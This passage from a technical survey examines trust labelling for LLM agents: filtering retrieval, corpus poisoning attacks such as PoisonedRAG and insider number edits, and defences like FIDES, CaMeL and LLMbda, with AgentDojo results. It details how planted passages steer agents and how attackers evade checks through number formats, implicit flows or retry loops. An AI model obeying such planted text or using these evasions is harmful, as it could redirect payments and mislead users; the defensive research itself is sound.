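| Take the top ten, then filter | none | 4 |
| Filter, then rank | three from contracts | 3 |
| Take the top ten with their labels | ten from the web | 1 |

Post-filtering returns nothing, because the web passages fill all ten places and the filter then removes them. Admitting every passage still leaves out the contracts, because labels don't affect the ranking. The system would have to retrieve thirteen passages to include the contracts, and the context label would still be 1.

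The context label of 4 in the first row is also misleading. The model has read only the user's question and the developer's instructions, and it may reply that the firm has no agreed payment terms. The web pages caused that reply even though none of their text reached the model, so the reply should have level 1 under the minimum rule. If the system filters first, the web pages no longer compete for places and the contracts' level of 3 is correct.

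*flexvec* (2026) reports a search in which filtering after ranking left only one result. An agent was looking for messages of a certain type, which made up 3,961 of 240,000 chunks. The system took the 200 chunks most similar to the query, then filtered them by type. The agent received no warning that anything was missing. Filtering first brought all 3,961 into the ranking. This filter selected by message type, but a trust filter applied after ranking can lose results in the same way. GitHub's floor could have this weakness if a search tool returns only its best matches, because the gateway filters what the tool has already selected.

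The usual remedy is to retrieve more candidates than needed. *Compass* (2025) notes that engineers find it hard to choose the right number in advance, so systems often repeat the search with larger and larger limits. With trust levels, an attacker can also get around any fixed limit by publishing more pages. If the system fetches 200 candidates, 200 well-matched pages can fill the list.

According to *Revisiting Filtered ANN Benchmarks* (2026), filtering first finds every qualifying match but is slower, because the database often has to compare the query with each remaining item one by one. Some databases, such as *TigerVector* (2025), avoid this by making a list of qualifying items and checking candidates against it during the search, so a single search is enough to fill the results. TigerVector's developers call this pre-filtering, though it fits *VADER*'s definition of inline filtering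 better. An operator choosing a database should therefore check whether excluded items can use up places in the results, whatever the vendor calls the method. According to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), relational databases commonly filter after the search, as pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension, does.

The operator can also keep a separate index for each trust level, because there are only a few levels and they are known in advance. A task with a floor of 3 then searches only the indexes for levels 3 and 4. Separate indexes also keep low-trust items from affecting which high-trust items a search finds. This can happen in a shared index even if the system never returns the low-trust items, because many fast indexes link similar items in a graph and search by following the links.

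A floor can't protect the contracts when the task allows level 1 passages, as ordinary questions to the purchasing assistant do. The system could then reserve some places, for example three out of ten, for passages at level 3 or higher. The context label would still fall to 1, but the model would receive the contracts along with the web pages.

### Displacement and planted passages

An attacker can push useful documents out of the retrieved results without planting a false claim or an instruction. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding-based search favours features such as brevity and literal matches with the query. The researchers wrote decoy documents that had these features but didn't contain the answer. Retrievers ranked the decoys above documents that did contain it, and the accuracy of GPT-4o models fell to nearly what it was with no document. Adding a false answer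 to the decoys reduced accuracy further. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures how much legitimate evidence remains after filtering, as well as how much planted text gets through. Even a filter that removes every planted passage may leave the model without the evidence it needs.

Most poisoning research measures whether planted text changes the answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack Zou and colleagues published in 2025, is the usual starting point, and *TRIS* (2026) describes it as the first systematic demonstration of its kind. Each planted text has one part that gets it retrieved and another that leads the model to the attacker's answer. In the simplest variant, the first part just repeats the user's question. Five such texts per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

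That number is now mainly of historical interest. Nie and colleagues repeated the attack on a simple system that retrieves whole documents, and it succeeded in 84 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model and question set. Success fell to between 12 and 17 per cent when they added chunking and a reranker. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages by how well they answer it. Chunking often separated the part of the attack text that matches the search from the part that misleads the model, and the reranker ranked passages that answered the question directly higher.

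Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for such systems. They make each passage self-contained, so that it survives wherever the splitter cuts, and tune the passages against a stand-in for the victim's reranker. The attack succeeded in 89 to 96 per cent of cases, and still succeeded in 65 to 86 per cent with four published defences. The researchers explain that some of these defences check for agreement between documents, while their attack needs only one passage to reach the top. Chunking and reranking therefore help against older attacks, but they don't replace a trust level.

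Other recent attacks use one document per question, but their success rates are easy to misread. *DenialRAG* (2026) reports 89 to 93 per cent success on the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B, regardless of the planted passage's position among five. The researchers always put that passage in the prompt, so the result measures how persuasive it was once retrieved, not how often a search would find it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) counts retrieval as successful if the search finds any planted document, even one written for a different question.

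The web experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more informative because they left retrieval to the search engine. The agents received the altered page in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, and 22 to 37 per cent of all reports mentioned the invention. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the reports, and the models that Nie and colleagues attacked date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be harder to fool. But a better model still has no independent record of a supplier's account number, so it can't tell a plausible false number from the true one if it receives only the false one.

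Zhang and colleagues couldn't detect the planted text by its style. They tried three statistical measures that flag unnatural writing, but the planted text scored as more fluent than real users' writing. They also tried blocking eight platforms with user-generated content, which in effect sets a minimum trust level by website. One agent then used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. Blocking also removes genuine advice from users, and it misses any open forum that isn't on the list.

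### RAGShield and the insider's number

A floor keeps outsiders' text away from the model, but an employee who can edit the contract archive could still change a digit in an account number. The altered contract would be correctly labeled level 3, because nobody below that level influenced the text.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) addresses this problem for government services that answer questions about taxes and benefits. The first version of this single-author preprint combined document provenance with taint propagation, which marks untrusted data and everything computed from it, much as the minimum rule does. The later version, cited here, still uses digital signatures to keep out outsiders' documents. But Patil argues that a valid signature can't expose a number altered by an insider, because the insider signs the altered document with a genuine key.

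Comparing embeddings doesn't expose the change either. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and it is 1 when the directions are identical. Patil raised a tax deduction in a passage by 50,000 dollars, and the altered passage's similarity to the original was 0.9998. (The paper's introduction gives the change as 15,000 to 65,000 dollars, and the body as 22,500 to 72,500.) The altered passage will therefore appear in searches about as often as the original. Patil tested 174 altered passages with two embedding models, and defences with typical detection thresholds caught none of them.

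Patil also offers a proof. Many embedding models average the representations of all n tokens in a passage. If the number occupies t tokens and no token's representation changes by more than B, then

change in the embedding ≤ (t / n) × B

If changing a one-token number in a 200-token passage leaves the other 199 token representations the same, the proof shows that the embedding moves by at most B/200, however large the change in dollars. In the transformer models that Patil tested, each token's representation also depends on the tokens around it, so the others may change too, which makes the measurements better evidence than the proof.

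RAGShield's later version compares the numbers themselves. It uses text patterns to extract each number and what it refers to, such as "standard deduction, single filer, 15,000 dollars". It stores these claims in a registry and checks each new claim against those from other sources. If three sources give 15,000 dollars and a new document gives 15,500, the system blocks the new passage. It also flags changes outside the usual dates, since tax values normally change once a year.

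In the main test, Patil altered numbers in a collection of 2,742 passages from five publications by the IRS, the US tax authority. RAGShield caught all 430 alterations, while a defence based on embeddings missed about 82 per cent. But the test favoured RAGShield, because Patil altered only claims that appeared in at least two passages, so the registry always held another copy for comparison. Of the 199 distinct claims in the collection, 113 appeared only once, and an insider could have changed those without contradicting anything.

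Attackers who knew the method did better in a separate test, where 43 of 139 attempts got past the system by writing numbers in forms that its patterns didn't recognise, such as "fifteen thousand five hundred" or "$15.5K". Patil argues that such forms also make it harder for a language model to repeat the false number, but a current model should have little trouble with "$15.5K". The test for false alarms used 100 general passages without government figures, so it doesn't show how often RAGShield would block a legitimate correction. The method also fails if most of the sources are wrong. Patil rebuilt the competing defences from their published descriptions instead of running the originals.

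The purchasing firm could use the same idea to compare the account number in a contract with the numbers on paid invoices. If they differ, the system should hold the payment until someone has checked the number, but the contract's trust level stays at 3 because the comparison concerns only accuracy. The firm could also record a content hash when it reviews a contract and store it where the archive's editors can't change it. That would expose an edit made after the review, but not a wrong number that the reviewer had approved.

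## Labelling the prompt and what the model writes

Because the model mixes everything in its context, its output can't be divided into parts that match the labels on the retrieved chunks, even when every label is correct. The whole output therefore gets the lowest trust level found in the context, and a single web page can lower the trust level of a whole run. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this, but each depends on an assumption that an attacker can test.

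### The context label, step by step

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES as a planner, a program that decides after each message whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. The version of their algorithm below uses the minimum instead of their join.

Suppose the purchasing firm requires level 3 to correct an agreed price in its order system. The user asks the assistant to check an order's price against the firm's records and correct it if it is wrong.

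1. The planner starts the conversation history with the developer's instructions and the user's request. Both have level 4, so the context label is 4.
2. The planner sends the history and the list of tools to the model. The response gets the minimum of their levels, so the model's request for a search has level 4.
3. The gate checks that the request's level is high enough for a search, and the application runs it.
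4. The result gets the minimum over the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. If the tool labels items separately, each chunk keeps its own level. Anything the tool writes to storage also gets the minimum.
5. The planner adds the result to the history and lowers the context label to match.
6. The model receives the longer history, and its next response inherits the new context label. If it requests a price correction, the choice of tool, the order number and the price all get that level.

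In this case the search returns two contract clauses, a message from the supplier portal and a page from the supplier's public website.

| Text in the context | Its level | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and request | 4 | 4 |
| Contract clause on prices | 3 | 3 |
| Contract clause on discounts | 3 | 3 |
| Portal message | 2 | 2 |
| Web page | 1 | 1 |

The correction has level 1 but needs level 3, so the gate refuses it. FIDES sends the model a refusal instead of the tool's result, so the run can continue. The assistant can still tell the user that the price looks wrong, because an answer needs only level 1.

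If the search had returned only the contract clauses, the same request would have had level 3 and passed. The context label covers what the model has read so far, so an assistant can do more if it reads the contracts and makes the correction before opening the web page. As under Biba's low-water mark, only a new run that carries over nothing from the old one, including summaries, restores the label.

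Microsoft and GitHub have built an experimental context label into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the command line. The assistant updates the label after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call, but enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools.

### Hiding low-trust text behind variables

FIDES checks each part of a tool result before the model sees it. If a part would lower the context label, the planner stores that part in memory with its label and puts a variable name, such as "#search_0.text", in the conversation instead. The model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call. Just before the call runs, the planner replaces the name with the stored text and gives the argument that text's label.

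Different parts of one call can then have different levels. If the user asks the assistant to forward the supplier's web notice to the accounts team, the model's choice of tool and recipient has level 4, while the message body has level 1. The gate can require level 4 for the recipient and accept level 1 for the body. When a call changes a bank account, the gate also has to check the account number, or a number hidden in the web page would go straight into the supplier's record. Microsoft's label format for MCP supports such checks by allowing separate labels for the whole call and for individual fields.

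With five levels, a developer also has to decide how much to hide. At a context label of 4, the FIDES rule would hide even the contract clauses, because reading them lowers the label to 3. The price correction needs only level 3, so the developer could hide just the items below that. The portal message and the web page would then stay in variables while the model read both clauses, and the gate would allow the correction.

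Hiding text works well for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data independent, in which the hidden text doesn't affect which calls the agent should make. Forwarding the three latest e-mails to a colleague takes the same two calls whatever the e-mails contain. Creating a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting is data dependent, because the e-mails have to be read first. By their count, data-dependent tasks make up 5 per cent of the office tasks in AgentDojo and 10 per cent of the travel tasks, but 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks.

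Text hidden from the model can also affect it through what remains visible. The model may still see how many items a search returned, so a stranger who sends ten messages can change that number even if all their text stays hidden. A list that strangers can add to therefore needs a low trust label itself.

One AgentDojo task shows why the visible fields must be labelled correctly. The user asks a banking agent to change the account password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines but showed the amounts and dates, and the model changed the password because one amount was large. Costa and colleagues count this as allowed because the model relied on fields labelled trusted. But they had labelled a field untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount, so in a real bank that field would need a lower trust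 label.

### Asking a quarantined model

A quarantined model with no tools can read the hidden text for the main model, which has tools but never reads untrusted text. Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

In FIDES, the main model sends the quarantined model a question and the names of the variables to read. The answer is returned in a new variable, whose trust level is the lowest among the main model's context and everything the quarantined model read. The main model can pass this variable to a tool without reading it. If it needs the answer to decide what to do next, it has to open the variable, which lowers the context label.

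FIDES can make an exception for short answers by recording an answer's type next to its trust level. Constrained decoding, which limits a model to outputs in a given format, can restrict the answer to yes or no. Such an answer carries at most 1 bit of information. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight carries at most 3. Free text has no fixed limit. A policy may therefore accept a yes or no from an untrusted e-mail but refuse free text from the same e-mail.

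For the calendar task, the main model first sends a query to check whether any e-mail requests a meeting, and reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, but it can determine an important decision. Suppose the purchasing assistant asks whether the supplier's page announces a new bank account and, on a yes, asks the user to confirm the change. A false yes wastes a minute of the user's time. If the assistant instead asks whether the new account is genuine, and makes the change on a yes, the attacker only needs to get a false yes. The policy has to account for what each answer triggers as well as how many bits it carries.

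A series of short answers can also convey a longer value. A ten-digit account number has 10¹⁰ possible values, or about 33.2 bits, so 34 yes-or-no answers are enough to convey it. The type in the FIDES label doesn't show how many answers have been combined, because combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. A developer who relies on the exception should count the answers separately.

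The quarantined model can still be wrong. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail containing an instruction to write an empty summary, which the main model then sends to a colleague. The attacker hasn't gained control of any tool, but the colleague gets a useless message. A stricter gate could also require a high trust level for the message text, but it would block every summary of low-trust e-mail.

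### Tracking each value in a program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels individual values instead of a whole conversation. The main model writes a program from the user's request before it reads any outside data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels, and a quarantined model processes untrusted text where the program calls for it. For the price task, the program might contain these steps.

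| Step | Level of the result |
|---|---|
| Extract the price from the contract | 3 |
| Summarise the supplier's web page | 1 |
| Request a correction, using the user's order number and the contract price | min(4, 3) = 3 |
| Show the user the summary | 1 |

The web page doesn't lower the level of the correction, because no model call received both the page and the contract. If the program had used the quarantined model to compare the two documents, the result would have had level 1. CaMeL still uses the minimum rule, but the program shows which inputs each value had, so CaMeL takes the minimum over fewer inputs.

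The method assumes that the main model can plan the whole task in advance. It often can't if the user asks it to explore, or to do whatever a document says. The method also assumes that the interpreter tracks every path by which one value can affect another, which is hard to get right. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that inserting an untrusted value into a text template made the value trusted in CaMeL. If a program built the sentence "The new price is 40 euros" from a number on a web page, the sentence would not carry the page's low trust label.

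They found another gap outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL gives the main model an error message and asks for a new program. The new program starts with clean labels, even though the error may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors the messages to limit this, but offers no formal guarantee. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, instead has the model try out programs in a simulated environment where all the data is trusted, and runs only the finished program on real data.

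### Regenerating an answer from fewer inputs

Another approach is to let the model read everything and then try to find out which inputs mattered. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Siddiqui and colleagues that searches for a subset of the context that produces a similar response. The system then generates the response again from that subset alone and labels it based on that subset. If the two contract clauses are enough to reproduce the assistant's answer, the new answer gets level 3 instead of 1.

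The second model call never receives the web page, but the page may have influenced the choice of subset. Suppose the contract archive holds a current contract and an expired one, both at level 3, and the web page contains a false claim that the expired one still applies. That claim leads the model to answer from the expired contract. The system then finds that the expired contract alone produces the same answer, drops the page and labels the new answer 3, even though text from an unknown author determined which reviewed document was used.

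The system could rule this out by always regenerating from all the reviewed documents, whatever the page contains. That would have the same effect as setting a floor of 3, which takes one model call instead of several.

RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2025, estimates influence in two other ways. One uses attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it computes the next one. The other uses a language model to judge which inputs mattered. The attacker's page can mislead a model that has to read it, so that model's judgment is weak grounds for a higher label. FIDES could use such methods, but Costa and colleagues left them out for simplicity.

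### Text that decides without being copied

The web page in the contract example affected the answer without contributing a word to it. Researchers call this an implicit flow, and they call ordinary copying an explicit flow. Implicit flows also occur in ordinary programs:

```
if the web page reports an amendment:
    price = price in contract A
else:
    price = price in contract B
```

Both contracts have level 3. A system that tracks only copying gives the price level 3, although the web page decided which one the program used. To account for this, a system can keep a label for the decisions that led to the current line, known as the program-counter label or pc. The minimum rule then becomes

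T(y) = min { pc, T(x) : x is an input to y }

Inside either branch, pc is 1 because the page made the decision. The price gets min(1, 3) = 1.

FIDES covers part of this problem by lowering the context label when the main model opens a low-trust answer. Every later call inherits that label, including calls that copy nothing from the answer. But the formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove, called explicit secrecy, is narrower and concerns confidentiality. It requires that, along any single path through the agent's possible steps, changing the secret data doesn't change what an outsider can see. It doesn't cover a secret that makes the agent take a different path, such as calling another tool. The researchers chose this standard because a stricter one that covered such cases would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. A trust guarantee of the same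 form would not cover low-trust text that changes which tools run.

An earlier system, f-secure, had trouble at the same point. Wu and colleagues designed it in 2024 so that an isolated planner writes structured plans from trusted data, and untrusted components carry out and refine those plans. They proved their formal model secure, but according to Costa and colleagues, the working system still let untrusted data affect the plans through implicit flows.

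CaMeL does track decisions, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses the effect of a branch that the program skips. Their example leaks a bank balance. The same trick works for trust levels, as in this program, which decides whether to hold a payment:

```
hold = yes
clear = yes
if the web page reports a dispute:
    clear = no
if clear = yes:
    hold = no
```

Both variables start at level 4. An interpreter that lowers a label only when it runs an assignment gives these results.

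| | Page reports a dispute | Page reports no dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "clear" at the end | no, level 1 | yes, level 4 |
| "hold" at the end | yes, level 4 | no, level 4 |

In both cases "hold" depends entirely on the web page, yet it keeps level 4. When the page reports a dispute, the interpreter never runs the last line, so it never lowers the label of "hold". J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

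Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close such gaps. The conversation with the model is the main thing an LLMbda program can alter as it runs, so the conversation has its own label. If low-trust data has decided a branch and code inside that branch tries to add a message to a higher-trust conversation, the program stops with an error. Code that the model writes runs with the conversation's label as its pc, so its results can't have a higher trust level than the conversation.

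The researchers prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language. The theorem compares two runs that have the same inputs at level 3 and above but different web pages. Because a model's answers vary at random, it compares the probabilities of the possible results. For results at level 3 or above, these probabilities may differ only because some runs don't finish, for example because a check stops them. If the sizes of these differences are added up over all such results, half the total is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if 2 per cent of runs fail to finish with one page and 4 per cent with the other, half the total is at most 3 percentage points.

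An attacker can therefore still have some influence by making a run stop. A single stopped run reveals or decides little, but CaMeL's tracking doesn't cover its retry loop, which would let an attacker do this repeatedly and extract a secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda the retry loop is part of the program, so the theorem covers it too.

The guarantee depends on correct labels at the sources and on checks before sensitive tools run. It fully covers trust levels only if the program contains no endorsement, an operation that deliberately raises a value's trust level. With endorsement, the guarantee still covers secrets, but low-trust data can influence high-trust results wherever the program allows it. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorems, and the interpreter is part of the same verified code.

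### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, mainly with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The basic planner keeps a context label but hides nothing.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Basic, with checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
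| FIDES, with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly. With checks, no attack succeeded against either planner. Hiding text therefore added no security once the checks were on, but it raised the agent's task completion rate by about 8 percentage points on average. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gain was 16 points.

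The lack of successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the untrusted fields by checking where the benchmark places its attacks, and a real deployment has no list of attack locations. They also left out constrained decoding, which few AgentDojo tasks needed, so the results don't show how safe yes-or-no answers are in practice.

The models in that study are now old. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL in 2026 on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without its policy checks and only 4 to 6 with them. Their own system, ELBA, completed 14 to 18 without checks and 8 to 10 with them. Twenty-one tasks are too few to be sure of the difference for every model, but the difference was clearer under attack. With checks on, ELBA completed 40 to 52 of 105 combinations of task and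 attack, compared with 22 to 30 for CaMeL. ELBA can choose its next step after reading data, which helps on tasks that CaMeL can't plan in advance, but it took about three times as long as CaMeL.

Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them, while Randori completed 36 with its checks on. Because there are so few tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide and overlap slightly, at 56 to 94 per cent for Randori and 11 to 64 per cent for CaMeL with checks.

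Part of Randori's success comes from endorsement, which its main model is allowed to write into a program before reading any outside data. Without this permission, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Endorsement also allowed the only successful attacks, 2 in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the gate blocks both this attack and the genuine payment.

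Their analysis also helps interpret other AgentDojo scores. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool that a program written for the user's task would normally never call. For instance, a program written to summarise transactions doesn't send money. Writing the program before reading the data is usually enough to stop these attacks, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the labels work.

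That protection has a gap. One task asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's main model wrote a program that read each instruction and had a branch for every tool. The model never saw the file, but the file's contents could now determine which tools ran, which is an implicit flow. An attack on this task succeeded twice. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

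### The dispute over granularity

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns of "label explosion", an extreme form of label creep in which everything carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one text from another. With ranked trust levels, everything ends up at the lowest level.

The FIDES results support this criticism for a planner with one context label, which lost 61 points on the banking tasks and 73 on the Slack tasks when the researchers turned on the checks. It lost nothing on the travel tasks, because the policies let many of the tools run after the agent had read untrusted text. A low label does harm only when a useful action requires a higher one. A single context label may therefore work well for an assistant that mostly answers questions, but an assistant that makes payments needs finer-grained labels.

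Microsoft's reply is to label each field of a tool's result separately, because a result often mixes data from several sources. In an e-mail, for example, the mail server may have authenticated the sender's address, but the sender could have written anything in the body. The planner can show the model the address and keep the body in a variable. This helps only if the model handles variables well. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 41 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 73 per cent for the basic planner, partly because GPT-4o confused variables or made unnecessary calls. With o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent.

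Zhou and colleagues limit the spread of low trust by giving a separate model call, a subagent, its own context label. The subagent's label falls when it reads untrusted text. The main agent can pass on the subagent's result without opening it, so its own label doesn't fall. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent may use tools, because the gate checks its label before each call. After reading a web page, it could still run another search but couldn't change a supplier's record. LLMbda offers something similar by letting a program copy or clear a conversation.

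A planner can also avoid lowering the label. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the agent fetched the full list of channels anyway and lost access to the tools it needed. Costa and colleagues suggest showing the planner the labels and policies so it can choose steps the gate will allow. This is safe as long as the gate still makes the final check, because a bad plan then only wastes time.

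*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes more ambitious research, such as replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input, measuring how the agent's actions change when an input is removed or altered, and tracing influence through the model's internal computations. Even if such measurements showed that most pages have little effect on most answers, an attacker would write a page that has an unusual effect, so an average over ordinary pages is a poor measure of the risk. A measured influence of zero would justify a higher label only if it held for every page the attacker could have written.

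There is also a limit to how finely anyone can label text that a model reads in one context. The paper points out that token boundaries don't determine which stretches of text should share a label. It suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages or source websites. These boundaries separate the inputs only until the model reads them together.

Finer labels also can't help when the user wants a decision to be based on low-trust text. Several AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill or a set of instructions and act on it. The payment needs a high trust level but really does depend on a file with a low one, so the gate is right to block it until someone authorized to do so approves the file or the payment.

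## Consolidating notes, memories and long conversations

A context label lasts for one run, but many assistants save notes for later runs. These notes pile up, so assistants also consolidate them, rewriting many notes, memories or messages into fewer. Summarising a long conversation to free space is called compaction. In both cases, a language model usually reads text from several sources and writes new text, which needs its own label. Systems lose labels more easily during consolidation than at any other step.

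### How a summary loses its sources

Suppose the purchasing assistant reads the supplier's web page about a new bank account and saves the note "Supplier's account ends in 4471". When another run retrieves the note a month later, it looks like one of the firm's own records, and nothing in it shows that it came from a website. An engineer who finds a chunk without a label can search for the original, because the chunk keeps the source's words. A summary replaces those words, so it may be impossible to trace the source unless the system recorded it when it wrote the note.

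This is laundering, in which a claim survives a processing step but loses its low trust label. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that a defence that inspects the note's content then finds nothing wrong. The summary has dropped any suspicious wording along with the source. The model can't supply the missing source either. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) lists "source attribution failure" among the weaknesses of language models, meaning that they can't reliably tell where a piece of text came from once several sources share a context.

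Ordinary code can also lose track of the source, even without an attacker. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. The system extracts short lessons from an agent's past tasks and merges similar lessons into guidelines. An early version rebuilt each merged guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and dropped everything else without an error message, including a tag that another team relied on.

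IBM's engineers fixed this with a test that runs after every change to the code. Each guideline records how many lessons it merged, and these counts must add up to the original number of lessons. If the model leaves a lesson out, the system carries it over word for word. A firm that tracks trust levels could extend the test to check that every new note has a trust label no higher than the lowest among its inputs.

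### Four ways to condense twelve notes

Suppose the assistant has twelve notes about one supplier. Ten came from reviewed documents (level 3) and two from the supplier's public website (level 1). Each note has 100 words, and a summary keeps a fifth of the words.

| Design | Result | Model calls | Words to read later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary | one text at level 1 | 1 | 240 |
| One summary per level | one text at level 3, one at level 1 | 2 | 200 and 40 |
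| A label per claim | many short claims, at level 3 or 1 | one per group of related notes | 240 or more, plus labels |
| Verbatim storage | ten notes at level 3, two at level 1 | 0 | up to 1,200 |

A single summary is the easiest to write, but the minimum rule puts all of it at level 1. A task with a floor of 3 then loses the content of ten reviewed notes. Anyone who can get one web page into the assistant's memory can cause this loss, even if the page contains nothing false. The design suits an assistant that only answers questions, provided the firm keeps the original notes.

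When the pipeline produces a separate summary for each trust level, code sorts the notes by their stored labels before any model reads them. The model call that summarises the reviewed documents never receives the web notes, so its output keeps level 3. This approach requires an extra call for each level in use, and neither summary can include the fact that the website and the contract give different account numbers. A further call could compare the two summaries, but its output would have level 1.

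When one model call reads all twelve notes and writes a list of claims, each with pointers to the notes behind it, the minimum rule gives every claim level 1, whatever it cites. Having code compute each claim's level from its pointers looks more precise, but the model that chooses the pointers has read the web notes. One of them could lead it to write down the false account number and cite the contract as the source.

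Separate labels are justified only if the model writes each claim in a call that receives nothing below that claim's trust level. IBM's system comes close, because it groups similar lessons and merges only within a group. It would also have to separate notes by trust level, or a web note that resembles a contract note would join its group and lower the merged claim to level 1. Careful merging also saves less space than one might expect. In one of IBM's tests, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, 144 of them from a single lesson each.

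Storing notes verbatim avoids the problem because each note keeps its label, but the model later has to read more text. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Lossy to Verified* using LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations.

| Memory that the model used | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |
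| Summaries, with full records when needed | 85.1% | 3,396 | 6.8 |

With summaries alone, 75.5 per cent of answers were correct. Whoever writes a summary must decide what to keep before knowing the question. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a severe peanut allergy summarised as "dietary preferences". In the existing summary-based systems they tested, 15 to 23 per cent of questions failed because the summary had dropped the evidence.

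The mixed design in the table is their own system, TierMem. It keeps an unchangeable log of the full records and links every summary to the log pages behind it. A small model judges whether the summaries are enough to answer a question, and if not, the system opens the linked pages. The researchers report a 54 per cent saving in input tokens, but this falls to about 46 per cent when the 584 tokens the small model reads per question are included.

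The links also let a system recompute a summary's trust label when a source's level changes. But TierMem cuts its log into pages of about 1,000 tokens, and a page could contain text from both the user and a stranger. A firm that adopted the design would have to split the log by source first, as with web pages, and lower the context label whenever the assistant opened a low-trust page.

Heavy compression may also make memory less useful. Jayaram and colleagues first asked a model for a small set of highly relevant rules and got twelve that read well. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, these raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 2.9 percentage points, while all 191 guidelines raised it by 9.5. The full set used 78 per cent more tokens per task than no memory. But a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 51.2 per cent with all of its 199 guidelines and 55.4 per cent with about 29 that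 the system selected for each task.

The purchasing firm could sensibly store the twelve notes verbatim and add one summary per level for quick retrieval. This takes two model calls, and the assistant can still consult a contract note when the summary leaves out a clause. Code can select notes by level and subject for each task, as long as every rewrite keeps those fields.

### When a new note contradicts an old one

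Consolidation also changes existing notes. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that a memory system should decide whether to add each new note, merge it, quarantine it, reject it or let it replace an older one. If the system compares only dates or wording, the web notice could replace the account number from the contract. Correct labels don't prevent this, because the new note would have level 1 but the level-3 note would be gone.

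The system therefore needs a rule for overwriting:

note n may replace or delete note m only if T(n) ≥ T(m)

The web notice can't replace the contract note, because the notice has trust level 1 and the note has level 3. The assistant can store the notice separately with a pointer to the note it contradicts, and mention both when someone asks. If the user confirms the new account, that confirmation has level 4 and may replace the old note.

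Merging notes can break this rule without anyone noticing. Suppose the assistant merges the web notice, which is at level 1, into the contract note, which is at level 3. If the merged note keeps level 3, the system will trust the notice's text more than it should. If the merged note gets level 1, tasks that require at least level 3 can no longer use the contract's account number. The assistant should save the merged text as a new note at level 1 and leave the contract note unchanged.

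Restoring an old copy of the memory is also a kind of overwriting. *ClawMMU* (2026), which applies the minimum rule to memory, identifies this as a problem that older operating systems with data labels didn't face. If the firm has lowered a bad source's level since the copy was made, the restored notes will have their old, higher levels until the system rechecks them.

A common alternative is to keep the newest note when notes conflict. According to Jayaram and colleagues, Anthropic's "dreaming", which consolidates memory for its agents, settles contradictions in favour of the most recent value. This helps with outdated notes, but on its own it would favour an attacker who writes last. Preferring the claim that appears most often has a similar weakness, since an attacker can repeat a claim. Even without an attacker, one of IBM's most frequently derived guidelines was wrong. The guideline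 was to stop reading a list when a page came back with fewer items than the limit, but the agent had assumed the wrong limit and missed every later page. Recency and repetition can help choose between notes at the same trust level.

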